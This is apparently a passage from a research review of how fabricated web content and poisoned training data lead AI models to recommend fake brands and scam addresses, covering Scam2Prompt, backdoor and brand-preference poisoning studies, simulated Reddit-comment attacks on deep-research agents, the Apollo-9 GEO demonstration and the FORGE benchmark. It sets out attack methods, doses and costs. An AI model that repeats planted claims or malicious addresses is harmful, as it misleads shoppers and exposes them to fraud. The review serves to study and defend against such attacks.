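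Some of the text the model had memorized was commercial. It almost exactly reproduced a press release in which a Chinese state broadcaster promoted a documentary. When given the names of certain companies, it also produced phone numbers and web addresses from press releases that public relations firms had distributed. DFRLab does not suggest that these details were false, but the test shows that a model can memorize exact contact details from a paid announcement, and a fraudulent company can buy such an announcement too. The model's training data ended in December 2023, so the test reflects older filtering practice.

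Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, provide the closest evidence that models absorb fraudulent sites. They found 28,570 pages still accessible from two lists of known scam addresses and had language models turn their text into ordinary programming tasks. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then wrote code for the tasks without searching the web. On average, 4.24% of the generated code contained an address that at least one of three security services flagged as malicious.

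The researchers then selected 1,377 tasks on which all four models had produced malicious addresses and gave them to seven models released in 2025. These models produced such addresses in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases, which shows that the problem carried over from one generation to the next. The higher rates are not evidence that the newer models were worse, because the researchers had selected tasks on which the earlier models failed.

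The study began with a case from November 2024, when a ChatGPT user asked for a program to trade a cryptocurrency and got code that sent his digital wallet's key to a fraudulent service. He lost about $2,500. The service's operators had posted instructions for using it on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust, so it seemed to have support from several places. Sellers who plant reviews on several websites create the same impression.

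Even so, the 4.24% is not a rate for shopping, because the tasks came from the text of scam pages, which makes a scam address a more likely answer than it would be for an ordinary request. The researchers also could not search the models' training data, so a model may have made up some addresses that scammers happened to own, although the large number of addresses makes it hard to explain all of them this way.

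### Planted preferences between brands

To find out what planted text does to a model, researchers have to train a model on it themselves and compare that model with one trained without it. Zhang and colleagues were the first to do this from the start of pre-training and then test whether the effect lasted through fine-tuning. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. Three of their four attacks used a trigger, a string of characters that activates the unwanted behaviour. For example, the model might write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

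The fourth attack used no trigger and is directly relevant to shopping. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing brands or products, such as HP and Epson or Fitbit and Garmin, and picked one of each pair at random as the favourite. They wrote 50 questions per pair with answers that preferred the favourite, planted 40 of these in the training data, and kept 10 for testing. For a test question *x*, let *y*⁺ be an answer that prefers the favourite and *y*⁻ the same answer with the brands swapped. The attack succeeded if:

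*p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) > *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)

After fine-tuning, the models still favoured the planted brands more often than clean models did. The bias needed no trigger, so anyone who asked for a comparison would be exposed to it.

However, the dose was very large. A share of 0.1% came to about 100 million tokens, but the team had written only a few thousand short question-and-answer texts, including a second set with factual errors, so the models must have been trained on each text many times. The test also compared two given answers, so it did not show whether the model would mention the favourite unprompted.

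A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that a much smaller amount of poisoned data could work for a different kind of attack. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and took a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a sign of gibberish.

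With 250 documents, the attack worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed. The attack worked on the largest model even though that model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an operator could get 250 comments into a corpus by trying to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting software.

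### Why a gibberish trigger is not a changed belief

The experiment does not show that 250 fake pages could make a model recommend a fake fitness band, mainly because the trigger appeared nowhere else in the corpus. The 250 planted documents were therefore the model's only training data on what follows the trigger. Fake pages about a fitness band would have to compete with a great many other pages about fitness bands, nearly all of which name other brands.

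Like the trigger, an invented brand's name appears on no other pages, so a few hundred fabricated pages might be enough to teach a model that the name belongs to a fitness band. Making the model choose that name over Fitbit and Garmin is harder, and Souly and colleagues did not test anything like it. They also left open whether the gibberish attack survives fine-tuning and whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. In a related experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

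Graf and colleagues came closer to the shopping case by repeating the brand test without a trigger. They used three pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and trained separate models for each. The planted text favoured one company, and the score was how often the model found a favourable answer more probable than the same answer with the names swapped. A neutral model should score about 50%. These are the results for the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters:

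| Planted share of tokens | Change before fine-tuning | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The model learned the preference, but fine-tuning removed most of it. The remaining two or three points could be chance, since there were only 20 test questions per pair. Larger models also lost more of the effect than smaller ones. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning, while the largest kept less than 15%. In these tests, the planted claims were laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers planted the same claims without the user and assistant labels, which is closer to how people write on the web, the largest model showed no shift after fine-tuning.

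The lowest dose, about 520,000 tokens, is roughly comparable in size to the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used in the gibberish attack, which came to about 420,000 tokens. A similar amount of planted text reliably produced gibberish in one experiment but shifted a brand preference by only 11 points in the other, even before fine-tuning. The models and texts differed, but the gap is consistent with the explanation that the rest of a model's training data limits how far planted text can shift a brand preference.

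Graf and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted preferences did persist. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and Zhang and colleagues tested models up to five times larger. Neither study shows which difference explains the conflicting results. Both teams used models far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, so the effect of fine-tuning on a planted preference in a current product is unknown.

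It is also unclear whether creating a preference in a model requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. The cost depends heavily on which is true. In a corpus of 4 trillion tokens, a share of 0.001% would be 40 million tokens, or around 800,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues used. Placing that many would take more than 600 million attempts at their inclusion rate. If a few hundred or a few thousand documents were enough regardless of corpus size, a small company could afford to place them.

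Other experiments have taught existing models false statements through further training, which takes less compute than training from scratch. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 40 false facts. The belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, so most of the gain came from the first 100 documents. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that false beliefs learned this way carried over to differently worded questions and, more weakly, to other languages.

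Labelling the false text does not fully prevent this. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models that could identify documents as false when asked still treated some of the contents as true after training on them. If pre-training works the same way, a consumer website that reprints a fake shop's claims under a warning could reinforce those claims.

These three studies show that a model can learn a plain false statement without any trigger. They are weaker evidence about the effect of false pages on the web, because the false documents were concentrated in a late stage of training. In *Layer of Truth*, for example, some models were trained on text that was at least 10% false. A fake shop's pages would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

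### Being known and being recommended

Fractl counted how often real companies appear in a corpus and then tested what models had retained about them. This is possible with OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute also publishes a searchable index of the model's roughly 4 trillion training tokens. The 128 companies in the sample had between zero and 28 million mentions each.

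Fractl first asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, whether it recognised each company, then asked it to name twelve companies in the relevant category. Of the twelve companies with fewer than 1,000 mentions, the model recognised ten (83%) but named only one (8%). Four of the twelve were newer than the corpus. Without them, the model recognised six of eight (75%) and named one (12%).

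The recognition was genuine. When Fractl asked the same question about twelve invented companies, some with names that began like those of real brands, the model recognised none of them in 48 attempts. There were no pages about these companies, so the control does not show how the model would respond to an invented company with a thousand planted pages in its training data. It might well recognise such a company, since it recognised most real companies with fewer than 1,000 mentions.

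The wording of the question also affected whether the model named a company. It listed Notion in all eight answers about "note-taking software" and in none of the eight about "enterprise content services". A seller trying to plant a brand in a model's memory would therefore have to link the brand to the phrases that shoppers use.

A model can guess what a company sells from its name alone. When Fractl had a model complete a sentence about what SignWell offers, the model correctly filled in electronic signature software. It gave the same answer for SignMos, a company Fractl had invented. To separate such guesses from what the model had learned about real companies, Fractl invented similar names for 113 of the companies, along with names that had nothing in common with the originals. Being a real company strengthened the link between name and product category about five times as much as the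 spelling did. Spelling still helped, so a fake brand with a descriptive name gets a small advantage without publishing anything.

The same correction greatly reduced the apparent benefit of publicity. Before it, the number of mentions had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily a model produced a company's name. Much of this arose because companies with many mentions tend to have familiar-sounding names. After Fractl removed that effect, the number of mentions had a correlation of 0.19 with what the model knew about the companies, which means it explained about 3.5% of the variation in knowledge. The benefit levelled off at around 100,000 mentions.

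Mention counts are unreliable. The word "Root" appears 11.8 million times in the corpus, but none of the 48 documents that Fractl sampled came from the insurance company of that name. Most of SignWell's mentions are under its former name, Docsketch. Errors like these weaken any measured relationship, so the true effect of volume could be larger than 3.5%.

The figure also comes from the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which is tiny by current standards, and Fractl notes that larger models have been found to pick up facts more readily. The recognition and naming rates have a different weakness, because they compare Claude's answers with mentions in OLMo's corpus, and Anthropic does not publish what Claude was trained on. As a marketing agency, Fractl has a commercial interest in the subject, though its conclusion that publishing for training data is the weakest way to gain visibility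 gives clients little reason to pay for that service. All the companies with mentions in the sample were real, so the study measures the effect of ordinary publicity and does not show whether a coordinated campaign for a fake brand would do better.

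## How fabricated content reaches the pages an assistant reads

An invented brand can reach shoppers through retrieval even if no model learned its name in training. For this to happen, a search engine has to index a page about the brand and rank it for the shopper's question, and the assistant has to pass the page's text to the model. A new shop's website is likely to rank too low. Text posted on a page that already ranks well, such as a popular forum thread, avoids much of this difficulty.

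### From publication to the retrieved set

Search indexes lag behind the web. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that new or edited text takes time to appear in results, and that search engines may later demote or drop older pages. (Tingwei Zhang, the lead author, is not the Zhang whose team planted brand preferences in pre-training data.)

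Once in the index, a page competes with every other page on its subject. For the query "which fitness band should I buy?", it competes with pages from manufacturers, large retailers and magazines, many of which pay specialists to improve their ranking. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the SEO industry is worth more than $80 billion a year, and they take its size as a sign of how hard it is to get a page retrieved.

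Even a highly ranked page may reach the model only in part. Some assistants read just the snippet, the line or two of text that a search engine shows under a link. Reddit blocks simple automated requests for its pages, so the research agents in this study normally received about 25 words from each Reddit thread. Software that fetches whole pages often cuts them to a fixed length or keeps only the passages that best match the question, which can remove a false claim near the bottom of a long page.

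A good search ranking doesn't guarantee that an assistant will use a page. In *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, Crowe (2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. Citations measure exposure imperfectly, because a model can draw on a page without citing it, but for commercial assistants they are usually all that outsiders can see.

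### Why user-generated content is the easier way in

User-generated content (UGC) is text that any account holder can publish on a site such as Reddit, Quora or YouTube without editorial approval. Luo and Chen contrast it with editorial and commercial pages. Publishing on editorial pages, such as those of news media and brands' own websites, requires some institutional authority. Only sellers can post on commercial pages, such as marketplace listings, and they must use a fixed format. UGC is the easiest place to plant false claims because a page ranks partly on the reputation of the site that hosts it, even though the site's owner did not write the text and may never have read it.

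Luo and Chen measured how many of the retrieved results come from such pages. They collected ten search results for each of 225 product questions, 2,250 in total, and classified each page by who controls its publication.

| Position in results | UGC | Commercial | Editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.4% | 28.4% | 19.1% |
| Second | 25.3% | 53.8% | 20.9% |
| Third | 23.6% | 50.2% | 26.2% |
| Fourth to tenth | 18.7% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
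| All ten | 23.2% | 56.2% | 20.6% |

User-generated content (UGC) filled less than a quarter of all result slots but more than half of the first-ranked ones. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the top three results was UGC. These high rankings matter because a false page in first place influences models far more than one further down.

The UGC shares are lower bounds because the researchers counted unclassifiable sites as commercial and excluded video platforms, which carry a great deal of UGC. Counting the unclassifiable sites as UGC instead would raise the first-rank share to 66.7%. Most of the results were in Chinese and date from April 2026, so the pattern may differ in other languages. The table also does not measure honesty, and most forum posts about products may well be genuine.

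### A simulated attack on research agents

An attacker who adds a comment to an existing thread does not need to get a new page ranked. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested how much such a comment could influence deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with cited sources. They ran the full attack on three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which used Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write their reports. For two commercial agents, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, they examined only the sources the agents cited.

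The study used 176 questions in 11 clusters, each covering variations on one topic. Topics included antivirus software, dating apps, brunch in Detroit, muscle-building supplements, how to cancel a Comcast internet contract, and whether to buy a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum cleaner. The researchers chose topics on which people value community advice and someone could profit from manipulating it, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

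#### Pages that keep turning up

User-generated content (UGC) made up 16.7% of the pages Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. These shares are similar to the 23.2% in Luo and Chen's mostly Chinese sample, although the two teams defined UGC differently. Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of each agent's UGC pages.

One comment can affect many answers only if the agent retrieves the same page for many questions. The researchers measured this with a recurrence score for each page *u*:

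recurrence(*u*) = (questions in the cluster for which the agent retrieves *u*) ÷ (all questions in the cluster)

STORM retrieved 163 pages of user-generated content that each came up for at least two questions in the same cluster. Co-STORM had 54 such pages and OmniThink had 40. The most extreme case was a YouTube video that OmniThink retrieved for all 11 versions of the vacuum cleaner question. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a single comment planted on one of them could reach users of both systems.

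Some topics had hardly any such pages. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced one recurring UGC page for STORM and none for the other two agents. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate those results.

#### Exposure and mention

Zhang and colleagues placed their own software between each agent and the search service, and did not alter any live pages. For each topic, they chose one user-generated page that searches frequently returned. The software changed the results only when that page appeared, adding about 13 words to its snippet in praise of something that did not exist.

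In one run, the added sentence promoted Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant in Austin. Co-STORM's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

No report ever named an invented product or business unless the agent had received the planted text. The overall mention rate is therefore the product of two rates:

*P*(mention) = *P*(exposure) × *P*(mention | exposure)

For Co-STORM, this gives 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307. The results for all three agents were:

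| Agent | Exposure rate | Mention rate given exposure | Overall mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The success rate of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract covers only runs where the planted text reached the agent. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented product or business.

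When the researchers altered three pages per topic instead of one, exposure rose to 66.1% for Co-STORM, 87.5% for STORM and 78.7% for OmniThink. Overall mention rates rose to between 33% and 46%.

#### How realistic the rates are

Parts of the design favoured the attacker. The researchers picked each target page from the agent's own earlier searches on the same topic, which an outsider could only approximate by using a search engine. They also put the planted words in the snippet every time, whereas a real search engine displays only part of a long thread and might never show a comment at the bottom.

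A second experiment avoided the snippet problem by giving the agents complete Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. With three altered pages per topic, the mention rate given exposure was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. These rates were 9 to 12 points lower than in the three-page snippet test, even though the planted text was ten times as long. The planted words still made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved. This test is probably closer to how commercial assistants work, because some have crawlers that can fetch whole threads.

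Exposure fell much further when the questions varied more. In a later test, the team gave Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements, adapted from real Reddit posts, and planted praise for a compound that does not exist. The text reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the compound. When the text did reach the agent, the report mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test, so the lower overall rate was almost entirely due to lower exposure.

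The subject of the question also mattered once the text had reached the agent. Co-STORM's output included the invented brunch spot in 88.9% of exposed runs, the invented antivirus program in 50%, and the invented vacuum cleaner in only 14.3%. The vacuum cleaner figure may be low because the question compared two specific models and didn't call for a third. Each percentage comes from a small number of runs.

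The researchers did not test how long a planted comment would survive on a real site. Triedman told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that attacking these systems "really is that simple". That fits the simulation, but an attacker on the live site would also have to get past moderators and spam filters. Zhang told the same outlet that moderators would struggle to spot short planted comments, because people also recommend restaurants for honest reasons.

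#### The commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues gave the OpenAI and Google agents the 176 questions and counted the citations in the finished reports. They did not attack these two agents, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). For the open-source agents, the share was between 16.9% and 18.9%.

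Gemini also cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question in a cluster, including a YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's service that appeared in answers to 19 questions. The researchers conclude that Gemini is potentially vulnerable. That is a reasonable inference about exposure, but it does not show whether Gemini would have repeated a planted claim.

OpenAI's 0.4% could mean that its agent rarely retrieves UGC, discards most of it or avoids citing it. Only the first two would offer any protection, because a page can influence a report without being cited. The figures also describe particular versions, an OpenAI agent running on o4-mini and a December 2025 preview of the Gemini agent.

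### The market for generative engine optimisation

Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) introduced generative engine optimisation in *GEO* as a formal optimisation problem, with no deceptive purpose. They found that authoritative wording, quotations, citations and statistics could affect whether a source appeared in an answer.

An industry has since grown up around the idea. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* cites an estimate by the market research firm iiMedia that the industry in China reached almost 35 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) in 2025, 67% more than the year before. The figure covers all GEO services, which are legal to sell in China, and there is no estimate of how much of the spending pays for false content.

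Deceptive GEO services can be cheap. Three-month subscriptions to GEO services on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and JD.com cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to a report by the news outlet Sixth Tone, as summarised by China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. Some websites now earn money by publishing the articles these services produce, for a few dozen yuan each. A GEO software seller told the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) that one such site could publish several hundred articles a day.

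GEO has also made covert promotion harder to recognise. Traditional search spam usually linked to the site it promoted, and moderators could look for the link. Marketers who want to influence an assistant need only favourable mentions of the brand, as Pixel Envy's *Marketers Are Hoping Brand Mentions on Reddit Will Influence Chatbots* explains in a comment on reporting by The Verge. The post identifies two such mentions of a coffee company in the Wikipedia article on James Hoffmann. The page's edit history showed that an employee of NP Digital, a search optimisation company, had added both. The coffee company is real, but readers had no reason to suspect that a marketer had written about it.

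### The Apollo-9 wristband

The best-known live demonstration of fabricated content in AI answers used the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that never existed. CCTV showed the demonstration on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer rights programme. The broadcaster's account, which the news site Huanqiu republished as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, describes two stages with quite different results.

An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO system on a shopping site and gave it invented specifications for the wristband. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fictitious customer feedback and a rating that put the product first in its industry. It then posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared on self-publishing platforms.

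Two hours later, the insider asked one AI model about the Apollo-9 smart wristband. The model praised its health monitoring, repeated invented features such as "quantum entanglement sensing", and recommended it for middle-aged and older people. Its answer drew on an article posted that morning.

This first result shows that a new post can reach an assistant within hours, but the question was about a wristband that few if any other pages mentioned by name, so the planted articles had almost no competition. Most shoppers would not ask about a product they had never heard of.

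In the second stage, the insider published 11 more articles over three days: eight supposed expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. He then asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a product. Two models placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations. This is the stronger finding because the planted articles had to compete with pages about real wristbands.

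Later accounts often merge the two stages. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that two models began recommending the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles went online. Luo and Chen's summary of the broadcast also refers only to hours, not days. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* gives the same sequence as CCTV, with two articles first and 11 more over the next three days.

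China Media Project describes "AI poisoning" as embedding hidden instructions, which would make it prompt injection. In CCTV's account, however, the insider used only false articles written as ordinary promotion.

The demonstration shows that the method can work, at least for some assistants and in a product category with many real competitors. CCTV did not name the models or report how many others the insider had tried without success, so the demonstration can't be used to estimate what share of assistants are exposed.

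ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its chatbot Doubao, according to Cheng. Alibaba said that they had not affected the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, because a model can reason normally from a page that contains false information.

The Star reported that chatbots still recommended the Apollo-9 to some users the day after the broadcast. Most chatbots later began telling users that it was not a real product.

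#### What the vendors claimed

The GEO sellers who spoke to CCTV claimed much more than the demonstration showed. One manager said that his company had served over 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform. CCTV reported no test of this claim, and vendors have a reason to exaggerate. The manager also admitted that his company has to keep publishing new articles to hold a client's position because AI systems change every week.

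Chinese media also reported on a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month GEO package. During that time, several assistants put the company at the top of their boiler recommendations, according to The Star. The company is real and may have ranked well for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the Apollo-9 case.

### Promotional campaigns on Reddit

The clearest English-language reports of similar campaigns come from Reddit, where volunteers moderate forums called subreddits. Around the end of May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental treatments, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for uses that regulators have not approved. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google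 AI Search*, the moderators said AI search engines draw more and more of their answers from Reddit, so "companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimisation, another name for GEO).

The ban applied only to standalone posts. TechSpot reported that members could still discuss both subjects in weekly group threads. Keeping the discussion in one place gives moderators fewer threads to watch but makes honest advice harder to find.

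One of the moderators told 404 Media about someone who posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about cholesterol. After other people had replied, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking for it. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and eventually deleted the thread. There is no public proof of who wrote the post.

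The moderators' statements are good evidence that companies post covert promotion and that at least some of them are trying to influence AI answers. They don't show that any chatbot recommended a peptide seller as a result. Zhang and colleagues ran their supplement test partly because of these reports, but that test was also a simulation.

Reddit removes much of this material itself. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes stealth marketing aimed at chatbots as a new kind of spam for the company. Reddit has a financial interest in the problem because OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use its forum content. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that AI tools have cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Those figures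 do not show how much covert promotion remains.

#### An experiment on the live site

OtterlyAI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, ran the kind of live test that the Cornell researchers had considered unethical. It created four subreddits, filled them with 240 posts over 60 days, and used bots to add comments and votes. In *Reddit GEO in 2026*, on the company's blog, Tousseyn (2026) reports that AI services cited the posts and that the new subreddits ranked sixth in total citations when compared with 126 established ones.

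The company's numbers are unreliable, since the same article reports 474 citations in one place and 3,740 in another. A citation shows only that an assistant used a page, not that it recommended a product. Even so, the experiment suggests that newly created communities with artificial activity can reach AI answers within two months.

Reddit removed all four subreddits around 22 June 2026 for breaking its rule against content manipulation. The citations declined gradually and ended around 8 August, almost seven weeks later. If this is accurate, a planted page can still be cited for some time after it is deleted, perhaps because search indexes or assistants keep older copies.

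### How quickly exposure can change

A much larger change also came in August 2026, when Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations in the United States fell from 4.01% to 0.44% in two steps, on 8 and 14 August, according to Tousseyn. Another tracking company, Promptwatch, measured a similar drop of 86.4%, to an average of 0.52% after 14 August. 久遠 (2026) reports in *ChatGPTのReddit引用が急落 GEO時代もプラットフォーム依存は禁物* that Reddit's share in Google's AI results also fell, but less sharply.

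Tousseyn links the drop to a ChatGPT update released at about the same time, but the cause is uncertain. Southern (2026) argues in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* that the usual explanation is incomplete. Older findings that Reddit is the most-cited site in AI answers, including an industry analysis that Zhang and colleagues rely on, may no longer hold for ChatGPT.

Even with an average share of 0.44%, Reddit can be a heavily used source for particular questions. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, found that for one answer ChatGPT searched a single subreddit and took six of its eight citations from it. The search covered the previous 3,650 days, so the results could have included comments up to ten years old.

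## What models do with a fabricated page once they read it

A model may leave a fake product out of its answer even when its search returns a planted page. To measure how often this happens, researchers skip the search and give the model a fixed set of pages, some of them fabricated. This sets the exposure rate at 100%, so the results depend only on what the model does with the text.

Early experiments planted instructions for the model. Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) used them to reorder a conversational search engine's recommendations, and Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, used them to promote an attacker's products. The experiments below use false claims without instructions.

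### How FORGE works

The most detailed of these experiments is FORGE, a benchmark that Luo and Chen built from Chinese shopping questions. Each test case took five steps:

1. The researchers wrote a question asking for the five best products or places of one type, such as screen protectors, running shoes or barbecue restaurants in Shenzhen. They covered 225 products in all, 15 in each of 15 categories.
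2. In April 2026 they sent the question to a commercial search service and saved the first ten usable pages, leaving out video sites, garbled text and nearly empty pages.
3. They identified the most prominent brand on each page. Software proposed candidates, and a person made the final choice.
4. On the three highest-ranked pages, they replaced that brand with an invented one. They kept each page's address, rank and remaining text.
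5. They gave the ten pages and the question to a model and checked whether its answer named the invented brand.

They ran every question on twelve models, which makes 2,700 cases, and calculated:

fooled rate = cases in which the answer names the invented brand ÷ (12 models × 225 products)

The overall result was 1,154 of 2,700 cases, or 42.7%. A case did not count if the invented brand appeared only in the model's intermediate reasoning, which shoppers don't normally see.

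An answer can also name a brand to warn against it, so Luo and Chen checked for this. In 99% of the fooled cases, the brand was an item in the numbered list of recommendations. Only ten answers contained a word such as "avoid" near the brand's name. Luo and Chen read eight of these, and all were favourable. One praised an oven for avoiding cooking failures.

Two controls tested whether models would produce the invented names without reading a fabricated page. In 275 runs with the original pages, no model produced one. In 1,680 runs with no pages at all, the software found five matches (0.3%). Four came from an ordinary Chinese phrase that contains the same characters as an invented brand, and the fifth was the nickname of a real backpack.

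Changing only the name makes clear what fooled the model, but it also gives the invented brand advantages that a new fake brand would rarely have. The invented brand inherits genuine praise for a real product, on three separate pages at the top of the results.

### Fooled rates with three altered pages

Every model recommended invented brands, but the rates varied widely. The last column shows how often the invented brand was listed first.

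| Model | Fooled rate | Invented brand ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% |
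| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 73.8% | 53% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, did better than both Claude models. With 225 cases per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The wording of the questions made little difference to how often the models were fooled. Luo and Chen reran two models on 75 products with different instructions, rephrased questions and some randomness in the output. None of these changes moved the rate by more than 8 percentage points.

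#### Differences between categories

The type of product mattered about as much as the model. The average fooled rate was 81.7% for dining, 60.6% for personal services, 60.0% for supplements and 56.7% for skincare. It was lowest for phones and PCs (22.8%), home appliances (30.0%) and electronics accessories (30.6%), and also fairly low for fitness equipment (34.4%). Models tended to be harder to fool in categories where they agreed on which real brands to recommend.

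Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an invented restaurant in answer to all 15 dining questions. Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model overall, did so for eight. The questions asked about places in Shenzhen, where most businesses are much less well known than a phone maker.

#### The same test in English

Luo and Chen repeated the experiment with English questions and pages from a US search, using ten products in each of three categories.

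| Category | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones (Chinese test: phones and PCs) | 43% | 23% |
| Skincare | 58% | 57% |
| Restaurants in San Francisco (Chinese test: dining in Shenzhen) | 87% | 82% |

In English, the order of the categories was the same as in Chinese, and eight of the twelve models came within 10 points of their Chinese average, but the ranking of the models changed. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 7% in Chinese to 70% in English on both smartphones and skincare, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 20% to 90% on smartphones. GPT-5.4 recommended no invented smartphone in English. Each of these English figures comes from only ten questions, but the Gemini increases are too large to dismiss, so it is unsafe to call any model resistant based on its Chinese score.

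### One altered page

An operator who gets a single page into the results has much less influence. Luo and Chen tested this on the 45 digital products, such as phones, appliances and accessories, using the study's six publicly downloadable models. They altered one page at a time and varied its position.

The fooled rate averaged 13% when the first-ranked page was altered, but only 1% to 4% when the altered page ranked anywhere from second to tenth. With the first-ranked page altered, the rate was 27% for both GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral, 11% for Qwen3.6-27B, 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 2% for the other two Qwen models. At the lower positions, the highest rate for any model was 13%, for GLM with the third-ranked page altered.

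The first page therefore has far more influence than the others, which is why it matters that user-generated content so often ranks first.

These one-page tests did not include GPT-5.4, the Gemini models or the Claude models, and they covered only the product group that was hardest to fake. The fooled rate for one altered page about restaurants or skincare could be considerably higher.

Luo and Chen also altered several pages at once, starting from the top of the results:

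| Altered pages out of ten | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 25% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 27% | 50% | 78% |
| 7 | 36% | 62% | 91% |
| 10 | 44% | 78% | 100% |

For some models, altering both pages had a larger effect than the sum of altering each one alone. GLM's fooled rate was 27% with only the first page altered, 4% with only the second, and 49% with both. Ministral's corresponding rates were 27%, 2% and 49%. This is probably because the second page seems to confirm the first. Each replacement also removes a prominent real brand that would otherwise compete for a place in the list, which may contribute to the effect.

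Qwen3.6-27B recommended the invented brand in only 44% of cases even when all ten pages featured it. The pages still mentioned real brands, and the model could also name brands from memory.

### Swapped names, added paragraphs and whole articles

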